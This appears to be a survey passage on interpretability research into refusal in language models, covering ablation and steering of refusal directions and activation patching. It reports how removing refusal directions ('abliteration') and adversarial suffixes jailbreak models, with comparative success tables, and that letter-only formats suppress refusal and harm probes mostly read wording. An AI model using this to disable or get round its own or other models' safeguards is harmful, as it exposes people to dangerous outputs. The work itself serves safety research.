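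### Would any direction do?

Changing a model's activations can alter its behaviour even if the direction used has nothing to do with refusal, so these experiments need a control. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B and also ran each one with a random vector of the same length. Leung decided beforehand how big a difference would count as an effect.

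Ablating the difference-in-means direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, while ablating the random direction left them at 100%. Adding the difference-in-means direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 16% to 84%, compared with a rate of 9% when the random vector was added. A second run with a fresh sample of requests gave similar results.

Matching the random vector's length makes the steering control convincing, because a vector's length determines how much adding it changes the activations. The ablation control is weaker. Projection depends only on a vector's direction, so matching the length makes no difference. In a space with 1,536 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for less than a thousandth of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation. A stricter control would remove a direction that is unrelated to refusal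 but along which the activations have components as large as those along the refusal direction.

Leung had first tried Gemma 3 1B, which refused only about 40% of harmful requests before any intervention. This was below the 50% minimum Leung had set in advance, so the result counted as a failure to test the model. It is not evidence for or against a refusal direction in Gemma 3 1B.

### Many directions pass the same tests

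Arditi and colleagues showed that a direction with these effects exists, but not that it is the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for others using gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation method also used to train neural networks. They optimised a direction so that removing it made the model answer harmful requests while changing its replies to harmless ones as little as possible, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

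They then searched for sets of perpendicular directions in which every mixture with no negative weights also had these effects. Such mixtures form a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured the attack success rate after ablating each one. The least effective directions had lower success rates in cones with more dimensions, though the drop was smaller in the larger Qwen models.

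These results rule out a unique refusal direction, but they don't show that the models have several refusal mechanisms, because a cone can appear even when there is only one. Suppose a model computes two signals, *a* and *b*, along perpendicular directions, and refuses whenever *a* + *b* is above 1.2. Harmful requests set both signals to 1 and harmless requests set both to 0. The difference in means is then (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Wollschläger and colleagues added their directions at the length of the original difference-in-means vector, so the directions in the table are also added at length 1.41.

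| Direction | *a* + *b* after removing it from a harmful request | *a* + *b* after adding it to a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| *a* alone | 1 (answers) | 1.41 (refuses) |
| *b* alone | 1 (answers) | 1.41 (refuses) |
| Equal parts *a* and *b* | 0 (answers) | 2 (refuses) |
| *a* minus *b* | 2 (refuses) | 0 (answers) |

The direction for *a*, the direction for *b* and every mixture of the two pass both tests, so they form a two-dimensional cone. But whether the model refuses depends on a single number, *a* + *b*. Any direction that overlaps enough with that quantity will seem to control refusal.

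The same example shows how several directions can each count as necessary and sufficient. Two on/off signals that can vary separately could not both be necessary and sufficient in the same circumstances, because if only one were on, its presence would guarantee a refusal and the other's absence would rule one out. Experiments on real models avoid this contradiction because they test necessity on harmful requests and sufficiency on harmless ones, and because the signals vary in strength.

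Another result suggests some variety among the directions. On Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone on each request and kept the most successful reply. With few tries, this worked better than sampling the same number of replies with one direction removed, but the advantage faded with more tries.

### Perpendicular directions can still affect each other

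If two refusal directions are perpendicular, removing one from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged. This independence holds only within a single layer. Later layers compute their outputs from the whole activation, so the component along one direction can affect what they write along the other.

For example, suppose an activation has a component of 1 along **r** and 3 along **v**, and the next layer adds the **v** component to the **r** component. The **r** component becomes 4. If a researcher first removes the **v** component, the **r** component stays at 1, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

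Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in real models. They optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. It uses cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two directions **λ** and **μ** are representationally independent if, at every layer examined,

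cos(**x**, **λ**) = cos(**x** with **μ** ablated, **λ**) and cos(**x**, **μ**) = cos(**x** with **λ** ablated, **μ**).

Two directions are independent if ablating one doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations. The researchers searched for such directions by penalising any change at the last token of harmful requests, so the independence they achieved is approximate.

They found several directions that were independent, in this sense, of the original and of each other. Removing any one of them jailbroke the models significantly more often than removing a random vector, although each successive direction had a lower success rate. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once steadily raised the success rate, and removing four or more worked more often than removing the original direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce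 a similar increase, so the number of directions removed cannot fully explain it.

Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. It is good evidence that refusal depends on several contributions that researchers can remove separately. But contributions that don't affect each other can still feed into the same decision, as *a* and *b* do in the example above. Removing both lowers the sum more than removing one, so that would also look like a gain from each direction.

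The way the researchers trained the new directions weakens the case for distinct mechanisms a little further. Their training targets were harmful answers generated by ablating the original direction and refusals generated by adding it, so they trained the new directions to reproduce the effects of the old one. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have prevented the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

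Optimising a direction for its effect may also find a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To test whether prompts could reach the first independent direction, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised adversarial suffixes to suppress it. The suffixes did suppress it, so prompts can reach this direction. They jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. But the optimisation also rewarded suffixes for making the model agree, so we can't tell how much of their success came from suppressing the direction.

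### Eleven kinds of refusal

If refusal has several mechanisms, they might handle different kinds of request. Models decline to help with crimes, but they also decline requests that leave out necessary information, require abilities the model lacks or treat the model as human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 such categories in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests.

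Steering gave different results. The researchers built a test set of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that each unmodified model refused exactly half of each kind. They then steered the models along each direction. On Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% for harmful prompts and at least 93% for benign ones. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a single shared control knob. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. For example, steering along the "humanizing" direction produced replies that stressed the model wasn't human.

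The evidence that the directions share a single control over refusal is weaker than those figures suggest, because the main results use steering so strong that the model refuses almost everything. Two directions that both push the refusal rate close to 100% will look alike even if their effects differ at lower strengths. The researchers also tried weaker steering and report the same trade-off between harmful and benign prompts, with refusal rising a little more gradually for the non-safety categories.

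Ablation separated the directions much more clearly. Removing one category's direction eliminated 0% to 14% of refusals on Gemma, 14% to 39% on Llama 3 8B and 1% to 74% on Qwen 7B. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of prompts across all 11 categories eliminated 81% of refusals on Gemma, 70% on Llama and 87% on Qwen. Joad and colleagues state that removing a safety direction made refusals collapse on most of the safety categories. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% figure for the same direction on Gemma unless the test sets differed substantially.

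The mixed direction is still a single direction, and simple geometry suggests why it would work so much better. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part and a category-specific part, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another and equal in length. Any two categories' directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues measured. Ablating one category's direction would remove half of the shared part from requests in another category. Averaging all 11 directions preserves the shared part and shrinks the specific parts, so ablating the average would remove over 90% of the shared part. Steering along a single category's direction would still work because steering more strongly can make up for poor alignment, but ablation has no adjustable strength.

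The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find more direct signs of a shared part. They looked for features (the autoencoder's directions) that were active more often in correct refusals than in correct answers. A small core of these features appeared in all the categories, and many others appeared in only one or a few. Steering with ten refusal features reproduced the effect of steering with the full directions, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

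A score that records only refusal or compliance misses differences in how models refuse. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) divides the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B into components for different categories and removes them one at a time. In one condition, removing a component reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. The model changed the subject or reframed the request in 15% of replies, and neither refused nor deflected in the remaining 10%. Keyword matching would probably have counted all 25% as compliance.

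### Backup features

Removing part of a model can also activate other parts. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched the sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets whose removal would turn a refusal into a harmful answer. They started with features close to the refusal direction and discarded those that made little difference.

Of the features that survived this process, 77 of 110 on Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 on Gemma were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Setting an inactive feature to zero should have no effect. But when the researchers left the inactive features alone and ablated only the active ones, the jailbreak success rate on the 861 harmful prompts fell from about 70% to 43% on Llama and from 33% to 12% on Gemma. They concluded that the inactive features must switch on when others are removed. They call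 these "hydra" features, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe this kind of backup in other tasks. Here too, it makes ablation understate what the active features contribute. Removing only the backups would show no effect.

As a control, Prakash and colleagues ablated the same number of randomly chosen active features. This produced no jailbreaks on Llama and five on Gemma, so removing arbitrary features is not enough. It is less clear what the backup features do. On Llama, most of them switched on at the marker that opens every text, and automatically generated descriptions often linked them to punctuation or programming. Ablation can push a model into states it would never reach by itself, so some of these features may be a side effect of the experiment rather than a backup the model relies on.

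Forcing the features on made Gemma describe meditation as harmful and, at higher strengths, refuse to discuss it. Llama did not describe harmless things as harmful, though some of its replies included the word "no". The Gemma result suggests that at least some of these features can contribute to refusal.

### Do newer models resist?

People have used Arditi and colleagues' discovery to edit open models so that they permanently lack a refusal direction, a practice called abliteration. Users on technical forums and the developer of a rival editing method say that removing one direction no longer works on many newer models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) ran a controlled test of this claim.

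Young compared five pairs of open models, each made up of an older and a newer release. Each edit had the same search budget and the same limit on how much it could change the model's first word on harmless prompts. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that were not used in the search. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused, with the older model first.

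| Older and newer model | Unedited | One direction, plain method | One direction, refined method | Four directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8, 89.9 | 47.4, 74.3 | 3.9, 14.0 | 42.7, 38.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88.3, 89.3 | 73.8, 90.1 | 45.2, 40.4 | 65.2, 67.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2, 84.1 | 33.5, 68.3 | 3.6, 65.0 | 27.3, 41.7 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 55.7, 73.6 | 32.8, 28.5 | 6.9, 4.0 | 3.7, 7.2 |
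| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1, 88.5 | 20.6, 54.6 | 13.8, 18.0 | 12.2, 21.9 |

Results with the plain method support the forum reports. It left more refusals on the newer model in four of the five pairs, and it did not reduce refusals on Gemma 4. But on Qwen3.8-27B, the plain method left 74.3% of prompts refused, while the refined method, which also removes one direction, left only 14.0%. Using four directions left more refusals than the refined method did on seven of the ten models. The plain method's failure on a model therefore doesn't show that refusal in that model needs several directions.

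These results come from a limited search, with one run for each main combination of model and method. Young repeated the runs on the smallest pair with a different random seed and estimated that a single result has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points from chance alone. Resistance increased most clearly between the two OLMo models.

Incomplete removal may explain some of the failures. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each component's output before adding it to the residual stream, which restores part of the removed direction. The intervention therefore violates Woodward's condition that an intervention must fully determine the variable it sets. When Young corrected the refined method for the rescaling, refusals fell by a further 19.9 points on Gemma 4 and 7.5 on Olmo 3.1. The correction also lowered Gemma 4's average score on ability tests by about 21 points, so damage to the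 model may account for some of the drop in refusals.

The same model can also depend on a refusal direction more in one setting than in another. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusals in ordinary conversation with refusals when a model acts through software tools, and removes a refusal direction in increasing doses. Wherever both kinds of refusal broke down, tool-use refusal broke down at a lower dose. Conversational refusal often survived every dose that left the model usable. Testing only one dose could therefore make the direction look necessary in one setting and irrelevant in the other.

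### What the revision leaves standing

The later experiments overturned the idea of a unique refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that pass the original tests, and Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal have measurably different directions. We also can't assume that removing one direction is enough in every model. It largely failed on Llama 2 70B with the system prompt in place, and Olmo 3.1 still refused more than half of the harmful prompts after Young's single-direction edits.

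Researchers have replicated the causal result with different models, prompts and graders. In many models, changing the activations along one well-chosen direction turns refusal off or on, and changing them along random directions does not. Even the mixed direction that worked best for Joad and colleagues is a single direction.

But a direction can control refusal without being where the model stores it. The direction might carry an earlier judgement that a request is harmful, which other parts of the model turn into a refusal. Removing that judgement would stop the refusal and adding it would cause one, which are the effects Arditi and colleagues observed. A direction can also control refusal merely because it overlaps with the signal the model uses, as *a* does in the example with two signals.

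*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) distinguishes between how easily refusal can be removed and what information the model uses when it refuses. On OLMo-3-7B, ablating the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero, though the drop was limited because the model seldom refused to begin with. The ablation left the model's ability to tell right from wrong almost unchanged. A probe could still identify moral content in the activations perfectly, and the model scored 0.73 on a test of moral judgement, compared with 0.75 before.

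## Reading harm and refusal inside the model during a jailbreak

Reblitz-Richardson found that a model that had lost its refusals could still distinguish right from wrong, which suggests that a jailbreak might leave that ability intact too. An attack could work because the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or the model could still represent the harm and answer anyway. In the second case, a monitor that reads the model's activations could catch attacks that the model doesn't refuse.

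Researchers have tried to settle the question by recording activations during jailbreaks without changing them. They usually find that the refusal signal falls, and sometimes that a harm signal persists. They have found it hard to establish that the harm signal measures harm.

### What a reading can show

The simplest kind of probe gives an activation **h** the score

score = **w·h** + *b*

and labels the request harmful if the score is above zero. Training picks the weights **w** and the constant *b* that best separate a set of labelled examples. Cosine similarity needs no threshold, but it does need a baseline. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.3 can be a strong reading if harmless requests score 0.03.

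A probe's high score shows that an activation contains information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose two of the numbers in an activation rise on harmful requests, but later layers use only the second to produce refusals. A probe on the first number could be perfectly accurate, yet setting that number to zero would not affect refusals.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) used several methods to extract directions for utility, roughly how good or bad a situation is, from a real model. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, gave the most accurate direction, but strengthening or suppressing that direction barely changed what the model wrote. The researchers concluded that it identified only "neural correlates" of the concept.

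### A suffix that lowers the refusal reading

Arditi and colleagues found one adversarial suffix that jailbroke Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small open model, and chose 128 harmful requests that the model refused without it. They ran each request alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a fresh random suffix of the same length. At the last token of each prompt, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction.

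The reading was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The researchers identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally draw most of their information from the request. The adversarial suffix shifted their attention to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped.

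The random suffixes show that not just any extra text has this effect, but they don't show that the lower reading caused the model to answer. At the last token the model is about to produce its first word, so anything that made it start by agreeing would probably lower a refusal reading there. Optimised suffixes that failed would have been a closer comparison than random ones, because they resemble the successful suffix in everything but the outcome.

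The result also comes from one suffix and one model. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found a similar pattern with more than 1,000 suffixes. The suffix dominated the information reaching the final template tokens, and the request's contribution shrank. Measuring activations only along the refusal direction may still miss part of what a suffix does. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes* (2025) reports that suffixes that transfer successfully tend to push activations perpendicular to the refusal direction as well as away from it.

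### A harm reading that survives the attack

*Representation Engineering* seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B from 64 harmful and 64 benign requests, and it classified over 90% of new requests correctly. They then added either a handwritten instruction about how to begin the reply, which got past the model's refusals about half the time, or an adversarial suffix, which nearly always did. The direction still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the model has a consistent concept of harmfulness and that something else must explain why it complied.

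The 90% figure covers harmful and harmless requests together, so it doesn't directly give the share of successful attacks in which the harm reading stayed high. We can work out a lower bound for that share under some assumptions. If half of the test requests were harmful, the direction missed at most 20% of them. In a separate test of 500 requests, Vicuna rejected only 16% of harmful ones with the suffix attached, so it let 84% through. If both rates applied to the same requests, at least 64% of them (80 + 84 − 100) would be both flagged as harmful and let through, which is about three quarters of the successful attacks.

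The bound is much weaker for the handwritten attack. Vicuna let 35% of harmful requests through in that test, so the overlap could be as small as 15 percentage points, or 43% of the successes. The overlap was probably larger than the minimum for both attacks, but the accuracy figures alone establish the claim about "most successful attacks" only for the suffix.

A direction can also stay accurate, in the sense of ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, during an attack that greatly weakens the harm signal. Suppose harmful requests score 8 and harmless ones 2, and an attack lowers both by 5. The two groups are still perfectly separated, but harmful requests now score 3, close to the 2 that harmless requests scored before the attack.

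The researchers also tried strengthening the harm signal in a way that depended on how the model already represented each request. Vicuna then rejected most harmful requests even with an attack attached, and still followed benign ones. This shows that a stronger signal can restore refusal, but not why the original signal wasn't enough.

Arditi and colleagues noted the conflict between the two results. The experiments used different models, suffixes and directions, so both results could be right.

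### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, offer a way to reconcile them. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that normally follow the request, so refusal seems to form at least partly at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, in models from the Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

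Harm and refusal are hard to separate because safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction computed from typical examples could represent either. Harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses help distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues collected plainly worded requests of both kinds, without jailbreaks, and checked whether the model's activations on them were closer to its activations on refused harmful requests or on answered harmless ones.

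| Request | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt group by what the model is about to do. On this account, Arditi and colleagues measured a refusal signal near the reply, and *Representation Engineering* measured a separate harm signal that the attack left largely intact.

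Zhao and colleagues raise another possible reading of the right-hand column. The activations at the end of the prompt might still represent whether a request is harmful, but the model might have misjudged these requests by then and answered them because it represented them as harmless. Grouping alone can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

### The reply-inversion task

They computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering couldn't show that the two directions represent different things.

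The reply-inversion task separates harm from refusal by changing what a refusal-like word means. Zhao and colleagues put a request into a prompt and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. They illustrate the task with requests to make a cake and a bomb. A direction that represents harm should push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that produces refusal words should push it towards "No".

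| Request | Change to the activations | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | None | No |
| Cake | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
| Cake | Refusal direction added | No |
| Bomb | None | Certainly |
| Bomb | Harmfulness direction subtracted | No |
| Bomb | Refusal direction added | No |

The results for the harmfulness direction are more convincing because adding it produced refusals in ordinary conversation but "Certainly" in the inverted task. A direction that encoded only negative words, or only agreeable ones, could not have produced both responses.

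The effect of the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding it leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because the answer about the cake stays at "No". But we would expect this direction to produce "No" anyway, so we can't tell from the cake whether the judgement was unchanged or the model was pushed towards "No". The result for the bomb counts against the idea that the direction represents harm. If it did, adding it should have kept the answer at "Certainly", but the answer changed to "No". This is consistent with the direction promoting refusal words, though it may also have some effect on the judgement. Repeating the task with neutral answers, such as two colours, would help to separate these possibilities.

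In this task, the model is also asked explicitly about harm. A model may work out whether a request is harmful when asked, but not when it is only processing the request. The steering results therefore show what the direction can do when the model is asked about harm, and the evidence for what happens during an attack has to come from the readings.

### Which signal do jailbreaks lower?

Zhao and colleagues read both positions during attacks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. They scored harmfulness by how much closer an activation lay to the harmful group than to the harmless group, and refusal by how much closer it lay to the refused group than to the answered group. They called these scores the model's "beliefs" about harmfulness and refusal. The refusal score was negative overall for jailbreak prompts, meaning that their activations generally lay closer to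 the answered group. The harmfulness score remained large for some of these prompts.

The paper says that "certain jailbreak methods" reduce refusal without reversing the model's judgement that a prompt is harmful. The conference slides omit the limit to certain methods and say that models internally identify the jailbroken prompts as harmful.

The researchers also used the harm reading as a detector on prompts that had jailbroken each model, which gives a better idea of how often this happens. On Qwen2, it flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. By this measure, the request still looked harmful in most of these attacks but harmless in a quarter of them. Both explanations of jailbreaks could therefore be right, even for one class of attack on one model.

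Other work also suggests that the effect of jailbreaks on these readings varies. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that one attack that succeeded 97% of the time on a Qwen model lowered the harm reading less than other attacks did. *HARC* (2026), however, describes jailbreaks as suppressing both the harm and refusal directions before the reply begins.

### Multiple-choice questions

A change of format can lower the refusal reading even when nobody intends an attack. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and on open-ended versions made by removing the answer options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. This held even for questions that Llama refused in most of its ten open-ended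 attempts, and its multiple-choice answers to those were about as accurate as its answers to questions it never refused.

On Llama, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions that the model usually refused, and about 0.035 for the same questions in multiple-choice form. Benign prompts scored about 0.03, and a reference set of harmful prompts scored 0.34. Qwen showed the same ordering, but all its readings were close to zero and it had refused few questions, so the researchers treat that result as only suggestive.

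They then varied the prompt one part at a time and found that the instruction to reply with only a letter was responsible, not the options. With the options but no instruction about the format of the answer, Llama gave a probability of about 0.5 to the word that usually opens its refusals. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05. The effect held for three wordings of the instruction, and Qwen behaved similarly.

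This result is well controlled and shows what in the prompt suppresses refusal, but the evidence about the mechanism is weaker. The researchers removed the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters to see whether refusal would return. On Llama, the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. The heads seem to compete with refusal, but removing them restored only a small part of it on Llama, and refusal did not return on Qwen.

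The researchers measured refusal but not harm, so their readings don't show whether the models still represented these questions as harmful. Correct answers don't show this either, because a model can answer a dangerous question correctly without representing it as dangerous.

### Probes that read the wording

Everything so far assumes that a harm reading measures harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on probes trained to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones in models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out requests from their training datasets but often failed completely on new datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 99.4% on familiar data but detected only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set.

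A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, usually scoring above 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests so that they kept their structure but became harmless, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, most of the errors disappeared. The probes had largely learned how harmful requests in the training data were phrased. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about killing (stopping) a Python process.

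These results don't show that models lack a representation of harm. When the researchers asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The information was available in some form, but probes trained on those datasets had an easier cue to learn.

This confound can affect jailbreak results in two ways. A template or persuasive rewrite changes the wording, so a probe's harm score may fall even if the model still represents the harm. A suffix leaves the request's wording intact, so a probe that had learned only vocabulary could stay accurate throughout the attack. That is a plausible alternative explanation for the 90% accuracy in *Representation Engineering*, because its harmful and benign requests came from different datasets, which probably differed in style as well as harm.

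### How a request ends

Zhao and colleagues read harm at the last token of the request, but that position has its own confound, the identity of the token. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, computed a harm direction there in 1-billion-parameter models from 75 separate pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of the last token accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the harm reading.

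The likely reason is that the harmful and harmless requests used to compute the direction tended to end differently. 84% of the harmful requests ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the average difference between the two groups included a difference in endings. When the researchers compared only prompts with the same final token, the readings from different training runs still agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74 in most of the data recipes. This suggests the direction also picked up something besides the ending, but we don't know whether it was harm.

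This finding weakens the readings, because a direction can have the right effect when added and still give a reading that mostly reflects something else. It doesn't overturn the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose models were different and mostly larger. A direction that encoded only punctuation also should not change a model's answer about whether a cake is dangerous. Anyone who reads harm at this position should match the endings of the harmful and harmless requests, or at least check how much of the reading the final token explains.

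In the same study, the refusal direction tracked refusals better than the harm direction did. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same pretraining data and safety training but different random seeds. The model with the higher refusal reading on a jailbreak prompt also tended to refuse that prompt more often. After correction for sampling noise, the difference in refusal readings had a correlation of 0.575 with the difference in refusal rates. For the harm direction, the corresponding correlations were all 0.14 or lower in absolute value. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, so its wording can't explain the difference between them.

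The researchers tested whether the refusal reading merely reflected an early prediction of the reply's first word. At the layer where they took the reading, they applied the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities. The resulting refusal score had a correlation of only 0.349 with the differences in behaviour, and controlling for it lowered the refusal direction's correlation only slightly, to 0.528. The refusal direction therefore contained information about the outcome that the word probabilities didn't yet show.

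### What's in the name of a direction

Arditi and colleagues, *Representation Engineering*, and Zhao and colleagues all computed directions by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues called theirs a refusal direction, while the other two papers called theirs harmfulness directions. Epifantsev and colleagues also called theirs a refusal direction, but they computed it by contrasting requests that a model had refused with ones it hadn't. The names depend partly on the data, partly on the position in the prompt, and partly on what happened when someone changed the activations.

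Data alone is a poor basis for naming a direction, because two groups of requests always differ in more than one way. The final tokens in Chang and colleagues' study are an extreme case. Joad and colleagues found a different direction for each of their 11 categories of refusal, so "the refusal direction" depends on which refusals a researcher collects.

Naming a direction after its effect is safer but still ambiguous. In *Representation Engineering*, steering Llama-2-Chat 13B towards happiness raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%. We could call this an anti-refusal direction based on that effect alone, but the researchers had computed it from descriptions of emotional situations.

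Even the effect can be disputed. A reader commenting on an online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that answering "No" to a question about harm isn't a refusal, since a model that refuses would decline to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the direction may directly produce words associated with refusal. Without the forced choice, they expected the model to sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No".

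That claim is narrower than the name suggests. The direction could promote refusal words as one of the last steps before the reply. If so, we would mainly learn from a low reading during a jailbreak that the model is about to comply. If the direction instead represented a decision to refuse, the reading would bring us closer to the cause. Researchers could test this by steering models along the direction in settings where declining requires unusual words, or none, and checking whether the steering still makes them decline.

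## Patching activations between runs, and the controls that decide what it shows

Activation patching can test whether a jailbreak works because the refusal signal is weak. To put the signal back, researchers save an activation from a request the model refuses and insert it while the model processes a jailbreak. If the model then refuses, something in the activation can restore refusal, but it may do so for reasons unrelated to how the jailbreak worked.

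### How a patch works

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when asked plainly but answers it inside a role-play. Following the general procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, a researcher would:

1. run the model on the plain request and save its activations;
2. run it on the role-play and, at one chosen place (say, layer 12 at the last token of the prompt), overwrite the activation with the saved one;
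3. let the later layers work from the altered activation, and measure how far the output has moved towards refusal;
4. repeat this for other layers, positions or attention heads.

A common outcome measure uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference (LD) here would be the score of a typical refusing first word minus the score of a typical agreeing one. The share of refusal that the patch restores is then

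(LD patched − LD jailbreak) / (LD refused − LD jailbreak).

If the plain request gives an LD of 4, the jailbreak gives −2, and the patched run gives 1, the patch has restored (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the difference.

Copying activations from the refused run into the jailbroken run tests whether a component is sufficient for refusal, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can pick out different components, as they did in the AND and OR models of refusal.

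A late activation reflects everything the model computed before it, so restoring it can bring back the answer even when an earlier component is still corrupted. The toy models didn't include this problem. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two. Restoring only the neuron brings the answer back even if the head is still reading the wrong word, because the neuron's saved value comes from a run in which the head read "Nobel".

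In the extreme case, a researcher could copy the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt from the refused run into the jailbroken run. The model computes its first word only from that activation, so the refusing first word would always return. This would happen with every jailbreak, so it wouldn't explain why any of them works.

### Choosing the runs and the measure

Ablation removes everything an activation carries, while a patch changes only what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from the same sentence in Italian shows where the model represents the language, and patching from a sentence about the Louvre shows where it represents the landmark. If the patch is between a plain request and a successful role-play jailbreak, its effect could come from any difference between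 the two prompts. A role-play that failed would often be a better source than the plain request, because it has the same format as the successful one.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much such choices matter by comparing two ways of producing a run that lacks the right answer. One swaps the key words for similar ones, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower", and the other adds random noise to the key words' activations. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise made the middle layers look important, with a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak almost disappeared. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words, depending on how many layers they patched at once.

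They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally reaches. Some of their evidence comes from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". The attention heads that copy the answer normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the repeated name preserved this pattern with the names' roles reversed, but noise split the attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that guide the copying then recovered the answer fully after a swap, but only about halfway after noise.

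Even the choice of which name to change affected the result. When Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name, most versions of the test detected only one of the three copying heads, but almost every version detected all three when they changed the first two names instead.

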